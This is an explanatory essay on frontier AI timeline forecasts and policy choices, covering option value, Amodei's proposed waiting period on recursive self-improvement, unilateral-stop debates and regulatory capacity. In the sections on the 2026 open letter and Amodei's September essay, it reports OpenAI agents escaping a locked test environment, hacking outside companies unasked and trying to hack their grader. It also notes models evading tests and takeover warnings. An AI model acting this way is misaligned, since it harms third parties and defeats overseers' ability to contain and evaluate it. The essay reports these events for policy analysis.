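# Near-term decisions about frontier AI when nobody knows how fast it will improve

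## What is uncertain, and which decisions depend on it

People have to make large decisions about frontier AI before anyone knows how fast it will improve. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build frontier models, which are the most capable AI models at a given time, and must decide whether to release each new one and on what terms. Investors must decide how many data centres to pay for, often years before they have customers. Legislators must decide whether to write rules for systems that do not exist yet, and funders of AI safety research must decide whether to back projects that need five years to produce results.

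A reliable timeline, meaning a forecast of when AI will have transformative effects on the world, would make all of these choices easier, but nobody has one. Serious forecasters' dates range from next year to the second half of the century, and several well-known forecasters moved their own dates by years during 2026. Meanwhile, some measures have a long lead time, which is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. Other steps are irreversible, meaning they are impossible or very hard to undo.

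### Three things that "how fast" can mean

Capability growth is the rate at which the best models get better at tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks it with an index that combines many tests into one scale. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026 by the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, put the frontier at 161 points on that index, gaining about 15 points a year. Because a point has no meaning outside the index, the forecasters also estimate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 2 means that coding work goes twice as fast.

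The group's simplest forecast assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so the time left until a target is the doubling time multiplied by log₂((target − 1) / (today's uplift − 1)). Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, took 2 as today's uplift, five months as the doubling time and 20 as the target. He thinks that at about 20, an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI. With these inputs, reaching the target takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028.

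Today's uplift is the uncertain input. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4, which is probably too high. The formula gives a date of autumn 2027 for an uplift of 4 and spring 2030 for 1.04, so uncertainty about today's uplift moves the date by two and a half years.

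Economic uptake, meaning how much people and firms use the models, can lag far behind capability. In November 2026 thezvi's AI newsletter, in issue *AI #193*, relayed the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's remark that only about half of the Fortune 500 had adopted AI, and with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI added that he still runs into Fortune 100 companies with no coding agents. These are impressions, and revenue figures don't suggest a slow start. By the AI Futures Project's count, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, and the forecasters expect growth to slow.

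Careful forecasters therefore estimate separately when AI will be able to do a job and when it will be widely used for it. A forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. It separately estimated how many more years would pass before AI did half of that work. One commenter combined the two estimates and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI would replace half of knowledge-work positions by 2030.

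The date of transformative AI is the year in which AI begins to change the world on at least the scale of the industrial revolution. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, suggests some markers for it in Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*: AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. The markers are vague and could come years apart. Ord chose them because most plans need to produce results before that point, since the world will already be in upheaval when later ones mature.

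If AI takes over a growing share of the work of building better AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, the decisive changes could happen inside a few companies while half of the Fortune 500 is still running pilot projects. An official who infers from slow uptake that there is plenty of time may therefore be badly wrong. For an investor in data centres, however, uptake matters most, because customers' payments have to cover the cost of the centres. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's parameters mainly needs to know about its capabilities, meaning what people who download it could do with it.

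### How wide the uncertainty is

Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with short timelines, gave a very broad forecast for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research largely automates itself in that year. In his forecast, which Ord reproduces, the most likely year is 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

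Other forecasters have been just as unsure. Epoch AI collected the leading estimates in 2023, and each had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 produced combined forecasts ranging from years to centuries, although the expected dates came about 30% closer from one survey to the next. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030.

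Forecast dates moved closer during 2026, three times at the AI Futures Project. In April, Kokotajlo brought his median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid 2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) forecast that this researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

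The size of that revision is evidence of how uncertain these forecasts are. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one the group now inferred. Forecasters who have just been that surprised have reason to keep their new distribution wide too, and a range of 35–65% is wide. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger thezvi reviewed the same evidence in *Quickly, There's No Time* and put the chance of that researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

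The forecasts of Lifland's group also assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. A government considering whether to slow it down therefore cannot read them as forecasts of what will happen whatever it does.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. By this he means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, to follow three to six years later.

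Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, has moved his estimate for AGI from five to ten years away in December 2025, to around 2030 in May 2026, to two or three years away in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His definition of AGI is much more demanding than Legg's minimal kind, since it requires every cognitive capability that humans have. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, which is a reason to discount his wording a little, but not the direction in which his estimates have moved.

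Some people still doubt the faster forecasts. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026) compares two of Hassabis's dates for AGI, sides with the later one, and expects no AGI this decade. The writer Ramez Naam made a more specific objection in November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts built on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real research task that AI could complete in four tries out of five grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and real work is seldom like that. But Naam had hardly any data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration changed the views of Lifland and colleagues, so both sides could be right about the company they were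 looking at.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists how much the gap between clean and messy work will matter as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Attempts to measure this gap are still small, unusual experiments: simulated vending machines, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

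*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, with what happened. Todd reports that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers did better but still expected it to be too slow. By his account, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18. This record should lead planners to expect new capabilities earlier. It is weaker evidence about how soon people will adopt AI, and weaker still about when transformative AI will arrive, because we can't infer from 18 months of steady gains how many more are needed.

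### Why a single date misleads

Ord advises holding broad timelines rather than short or long ones, for two reasons. First, well-informed people from different fields disagree, so anyone who adopts a narrow range must assume that nearly all of the others are mistaken. Second, most forecasters whom the public associates with a single date have broad distributions themselves. The first reason is strongest when the experts' errors are independent, but Todd's scoring suggests that most of them erred in the same direction. A planner can accept that and still keep a broad distribution, with more weight on early years than a simple average of the experts' forecasts would give.

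Any single number from Kokotajlo's distribution would mislead. If he gives the peak, 2028, listeners hear a prediction that he thought would probably be wrong. If he gives the median, which was four years away when Ord wrote, most of them understand "three to five years" and miss the 10% chance of less than a year and the 10% chance of more than 25. Ord converts the distribution into US presidential terms, with a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of planning for the wrong one.

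The fast case, in which transformative AI arrives within about five years, and the slow case, in which it takes a decade or longer, also differ in the conditions under which it would arrive. If it arrived in 2028, Ord expects roughly the same companies and technology as today, and the same American president. By 2035, a burst bubble might have removed the leading firms, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment from AI might have changed what voters will accept. A rule that names today's market leaders would therefore suit the fast case better than the slow one. Predicting a specific year also carries a risk, because if the year passes without transformative AI, the public dismisses the people who named it and whatever they were warning about.

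This uncertainty doesn't entitle a minister to pick whichever date is convenient. Ord compares that to a mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the volcano beside the town will erupt next year, and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. The mayor can't wait for the experts to agree either, because the eruption is what will settle the question. In the Forethought essay, Ord recommends that governments hedge by taking measures against an early arrival even if they think it unlikely, because being unprepared would do so much harm. On the blog where he discussed the November forecasts, thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

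### Five kinds of decision

How much the spread of dates matters varies a good deal from one decision to another. The lead times below are rough.

| Decision | Lead time | Can anyone undo it? | How far the best choice differs between the fast and the slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release: giving outsiders access to a new model | Days or weeks once the model exists | Yes, while the model runs only on the developer's computers. No, for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run | Greatly for open weights; less for access that the developer can cut off |
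| Deployment: putting AI to work in firms, public services and AI research | Months to years | Mostly, at a cost that rises as people come to depend on it | Little for ordinary office work; greatly for AI that helps to build the next AI |
| Safety work | Weeks to test a current model; five years or more to found a research field | Money can move to another project, but the years are gone | Greatly: quick work on existing systems in the fast case, new fields and institutions in the slow one |
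| Law | A year or more for a statute, usually longer for a treaty | Yes on paper, though repeal is slow too | Greatly for limits on development; little for reporting duties and outside tests |
| Computing capacity | Often years, for the building, the chips and the power | Hardly, under a take-or-pay commitment, which binds the buyer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity | Greatly: buyers who order too little cannot catch up in the fast case, and buyers who order too much may go bankrupt in the slow one |

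A measure marked "little" in the last column is close to what planners call a no-regret measure, one worth taking whether progress is fast or slow. For example, a legislature can pass reporting duties without first settling what it believes about 2027. Decisions are harder when the best choice depends heavily on the date and the step has a long lead time or can't be reversed. Publishing the weights of a very capable model takes an afternoon and can't be undone, and whether it was wise may depend on how quickly other models overtake that model and how well prepared its potential victims are.

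### What it is worth to wait

Option value here means the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026), a paper about work that resists automation, summarises the classic economic results. In a 1974 paper on environmental economics, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the ability to act differently later has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it cannot reverse the flooding. In 1994 Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck extended the idea to any commitment that is irreversible, uncertain in its outcome and flexible in its timing. Whoever can make such a commitment holds something like a financial option, and committing uses it up. The expected gain from committing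 therefore has to exceed the value of that option.

Suppose a company has a new model whose release would bring a benefit of 100, in arbitrary units, with probability 0.7 and a loss of 200 with probability 0.3. The company cannot take the release back. Releasing now has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, compared with 0 for never releasing, so a company that thought these were its only options would release the model.

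Now suppose the company can also wait a year. Waiting reduces the benefit by a tenth, to 90, but by the end of the year the company knows whether the model is harmful. If it is, the company doesn't release it and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 90 = 63, compared with 10 for releasing now. The difference of 53 is the option value the company would lose by releasing immediately.

These numbers also produce the higher bar that Dixit and Pindyck describe. If p is the probability of the good outcome, a company choosing between releasing now and never releasing should release when p is above two-thirds. Once it can wait and learn, releasing at once is worth 300p − 200 and waiting is worth 90p, so it should release at once only if p is above about 95%.

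Li goes too far in also concluding that maximising expected value systematically undervalues keeping a choice open and so pushes AI systems towards irreversible acts. Every figure above is an expected value. The undervaluing comes from leaving "wait a year, then choose" off the list of the company's options, a mistake humans make as readily as machines.

However, this result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the company can withdraw a harmful release at a loss of 20, releasing now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than the 63 from waiting. Waiting is better only if the loss from withdrawal is more than about 23. If the release is irreversible, as before, but the company learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 200 = 3, less than the 10 from releasing now. Even a 12% chance of learning during the year whether the release is harmful would make waiting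 the better choice.

The decision is less sensitive to losses from delay than one might guess. With full learning and no way to withdraw, releasing now becomes the better choice only if the year's delay destroys more than about 86% of the benefit. But the example counts only the company's own benefit. It leaves out the possibility that a rival releases something worse in the meantime, and the patients who die during the year for lack of a treatment that the model would have helped find.

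The four main views on what to do about frontier AI each concern a different part of this calculation. People who want to slow development now think that the loss could be permanent and far larger than 200, and that safety researchers would use a year's delay to learn a great deal. A second group would now build the power to act and decide later whether to use it. They want to make withdrawal possible and easy, which means funding the means to withdraw before anyone needs them. A third group would strengthen society's defences while waiting for evidence before restricting anything. They doubt that holding a model back teaches much, because they think people learn about a technology's dangers largely by using it, and they expect better defences to reduce the 200. A fourth group thinks that delay itself does the irreversible harm, so "a tenth of the benefit" badly understates the loss from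 a year's delay.

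## The case for slowing development now

People who want to slow AI development now think governments and companies must act before anyone knows how fast AI will improve, because rapid improvement is likely enough to justify acting and a disaster resulting from it would be permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports that some of them ask whether it would not be wildly irresponsible to expose the whole species to even a one in ten chance of annihilation. Others also think the danger is close. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. As thezvi reports, Christiano called for a pause until security and alignment (making a model reliably pursue the aims its developers intend) are in a much better state.

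Advocates of slowing down would not wait for proof of danger because the possible loss is so large. In the earlier example, a company could release its model now or wait a year and learn whether it is harmful. With a possible loss of 200, the company had to be about 95% sure the model was safe to justify releasing it immediately. With a possible loss of 10,000, it would have to be 99.9% sure. But waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime, so the case for slowing down depends on what people would do with the time.

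### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 one

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months, but the laboratories continued.

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that today's models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and had no significant ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

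This is a good argument about laboratory research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted to use the six months to agree on shared safety protocols and speed up work on regulation. Neither task required a more capable model. Amodei himself now counts time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down, and that benefit was available in 2023 too.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) provides much of the evidence that models now help to build their successors. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. People set the goal in these tests, and Anthropic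 found that its models were still much weaker at choosing goals themselves.

On 28 July, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back joint work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by a later count (Simon Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

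That headline overstates the request, since the signatories wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI's statement of support, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, places the need for pacing "at some point in the future". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had more immediate reasons for concern, because the company's agents had just escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

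### Amodei's September essay

In September Amodei went from asking for the tools to asking for the slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but the agents acted as a devoted group, attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults could spread a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

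The plan has three steps, though not in a strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access like an employee's, including desks, access badges and company laptops, according to the Indian Express. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, the US and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

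According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei would start those international talks with narrow subjects. Governments could first ban uses such as developing biological weapons, then require safety assessments before a release, then limit AI's ability to improve itself, and finally restrict the general pace of development. Amodei considers a full global pause unlikely because a country could secretly break the agreement.

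Training would continue under these proposals. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and wants outsiders to confirm that they have. Companies would use the time to fix weaknesses in their monitoring and in the sealed environments where they run models, and to do more research on alignment and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They would also improve their tests, since powerful models may evade the existing ones. Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" of this work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

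Altman publicly agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also backed the call, according to a December Axios report, *AI leaders beg*.

### The five principles of November

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for US legislation, naming five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Hot Air's hostile article *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) has one of the fullest summaries of them.

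1. Risk assessment. A company would have to assess the risks each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, and also its training or internal use.
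3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators on the terms of the September essay. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors work inside the banks.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei would probably exempt work on alignment and security.
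5. Pacing the frontier. An agency would set capability thresholds and attach safety and security requirements to each. It would block any model that crossed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

The waiting period addresses the difficulty of defining which uses of AI in AI development to forbid. AI companies have used models for years to write routine code and filter data, and nobody proposes to ban that. But a model could also design its successor, which would design the next one, with no human understanding any of it. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should let it happen. A compulsory wait, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, would allow the routine uses but give people a chance to examine each new model before it helps build another.

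Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said no safety incident caused the delay, and that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

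### How much time the waiting period would buy

A rule requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland suspects the delay would be slightly longer.

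Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The effect is small because a company's researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They did the calculation with a model that Lifland's group had built, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation.

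If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days for each new model, and a two-year delay would require a wait of almost a year. The actual waits would probably need to be longer, because the 60-day wait produced less delay per day than the 14-day one. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore be the most important part of the speed limit.

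The power to block models could provide more time, since a model that failed its requirements would have to wait until it met them. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists do not yet know how to reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so companies could continue dangerously with official approval (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Lifland's group would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei doubts this approach because he thinks companies could evade computing limits more easily than assessments of how a model behaves.

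### What has to go right with the time

Even a full year would help only under several other conditions. One is that today's models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for lessons to carry over. Amodei's comparison with bacteria explains why the models of 2023 were too different, but it doesn't show that those of 2026 are close enough. A method that works on a model weaker than its overseers may fail on one stronger than they are.

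Companies would also have to spend the time on safety. The six-week delay at Anthropic is modest evidence that they can, since staff did move to security work. But fixing security issues in internal systems is the easiest of Amodei's four tasks to speed up by adding people. It is harder to say how much alignment research advances in six weeks, and a company still allowed to do capability research has a commercial reason to put its best people on it.

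Outsiders would need to be able to check that companies keep their promises. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the commitments by Anthropic and then OpenAI to admit evaluators, but reports that neither has given them full employee-like access, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that a law could define a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't game. If he is right, outside evaluation, which the plan relies on to check every other promise, is already weaker than Amodei described.

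Finally, a year or two of slowdown would have to be enough. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks reducing the risk that far probably requires an international agreement.

### People who would stop altogether

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a global ban on building superintelligence. Bostrom describes their proposal as a treaty of unlimited duration, though he notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They disagree with Amodei about how hard alignment is. According to thezvi's summary in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Yudkowsky and people who think like him argue that developers have to hit a very precise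 target on the first try, and that if they ask AI to do the alignment research for them, it will miss something essential.

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", so a modest delay that leads to better choices is worth a lot. Yudkowsky and Soares think no company now knows what the right choices are, and anyone who agrees will see pacing as a slower route to disaster. The two sides disagree much less about when superintelligence could arrive, so better forecasts would do little to settle their argument. Better evidence about whether alignment methods still work as models grow stronger would help more.

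Other proposals fall between pacing and a permanent ban. Lifland's group wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The group's plan for a deal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a joint pause of a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

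Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Only the first reason is about rivals, so he might not support a pause even if a treaty bound everyone.

### Whether one company can slow down alone

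Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever the others do, because it either wins against slower rivals or avoids falling behind fast ones. Yet they might all prefer that everyone slowed down. In such a game, a company that slows down alone falls behind and does little to improve safety, since others build the dangerous model anyway.

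Anthropic has taken roughly this position. It said in its June report that it would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It took a similar position in the securities filing it made before selling shares to the public in November. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but believes the whole industry must do the rest of the pacing. He also reports that its core business plan is to "close the loop" of recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who read only the filing would think that Anthropic meant to speed up recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wants the law to slow.

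The critic Nathan Calvin made the related point that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies (recounted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The November measures fit this mixed record, since Anthropic did act alone, but its wait is 14 days and Amodei thinks the law should require at least 60.

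Campaigners for a unilateral stop dispute the prisoner's dilemma's assumption that one company's choice does not change what the others do. They argue that if a leading company stopped and explained why, governments and the public would take the danger far more seriously, a strategy nicknamed SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, adds a moral argument that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever others do. He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, waiting 14 days for each generation would postpone it by 84 days.

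Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supports a global pause but opposes this strategy. He thinks a pause probably won't happen, so humanity's chances depend heavily on safety-minded people working inside the leading companies when superintelligence arrives. If they all quit, the remaining staff will care less about safety. He estimates the overall chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks a very well-run effort without a global pause would succeed more than 90% of the time. Much of his argument rests on those numbers, and the writer Oliver Habryka found it wild to expect that one side could solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. In the essay on SURA, thezvi accepts that companies need a fallback plan but thinks public resignations help win a pause and racing uses up valuable time.

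There is little evidence so far on whether rivals would follow a company that slowed down. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit evaluators, so one company's example can spread. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, and no frontier company has yet tested how rivals would respond if it stopped development for a year.

### Whose interests a slowdown serves

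Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) points out that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. Hot Air's columnist argues that few people outside the AI safety movement could do the audits, and that Anthropic is so close to that movement that its associates would end up inspecting its rivals.

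Amodei replies that the rules he supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies, and he would allow government staff to serve as the evaluators. A sharper complaint, published in Hot Air, concerns sample legislation that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations. Today's frontier models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the definition would also cover many smaller developers. The objection is fair, but legislators could fix this by raising the number, and it doesn't show that slowing development at the actual frontier is a mistake.

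People who want stronger rules accuse Anthropic of the opposite fault. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says that the only federal bill the company has promoted would override some state laws and let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned earlier proposals into legal language and that the pacing ideas were too new to include (thezvi quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). As a test, Bullock suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports that bill. Anthropic's answer would be better evidence of its motives than its essays or its critics' suspicions.

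Competition law is both an argument against a coordinated slowdown and a practical obstacle to one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Companies that privately agreed to delay their products, even for good reasons, would come close to doing what competition law forbids.

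A statute would avoid most of this problem, because a company that obeys a compulsory waiting period has made no agreement with its rivals. US courts have also long allowed competitors to lobby together for laws that restrict competition. But a statute takes time, and Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards together in the meantime, when their legal position is weakest. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned in November opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance could make it safer for companies to share test methods and incident reports, but regulators would find it much harder to approve a private agreement about how fast each company may improve its products.

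## The case for building the power to act now and deciding later

A law like the one Amodei proposes needs officials who can test a frontier model, judge a company's risk report and keep the rules current, and governments struggle to hire such people. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026) argue that governments should build this ability now and wait until they know more to decide how far to restrict AI. Winter directs LawAI, where Bullock is a senior research fellow.

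The case for building the power to act now rests on four assumptions. First, transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years. Second, nobody knows what it will be able to do, what dangers and benefits it will bring, or how society should handle them. Third, a technology with such large effects and obvious military uses will inevitably need some government oversight. Fourth, institutions able to provide that oversight take years to build, so a government that waits until transformative AI exists will start too late.

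The claim about lead times matters most, because a government that could hire a competent regulator in a month would have little reason to prepare. But long lead times also limit the strategy. If AI transforms the world by 2028, an agency founded in 2026 may still be recruiting. Winter and Bullock concede that most of the preparation will be redundant if progress stalls, though the waste would be mainly public money. Preparation is therefore most useful if transformative AI does arrive, but only after the agency is ready.

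### Why not leave it to the market, or write strict rules now

Winter and Bullock take the case for leaving AI alone seriously, and think that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing smoke that nuclear plants would have prevented. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons without government interference. If AI becomes transformative, its military uses may be comparable to those weapons, so people who expect it to need no new rules usually assume, without saying so, that it won't become very powerful. Failing to prepare could also lead to the heavy regulation that libertarians fear, since a frightened government without expert staff is likely to write harsh and clumsy rules.

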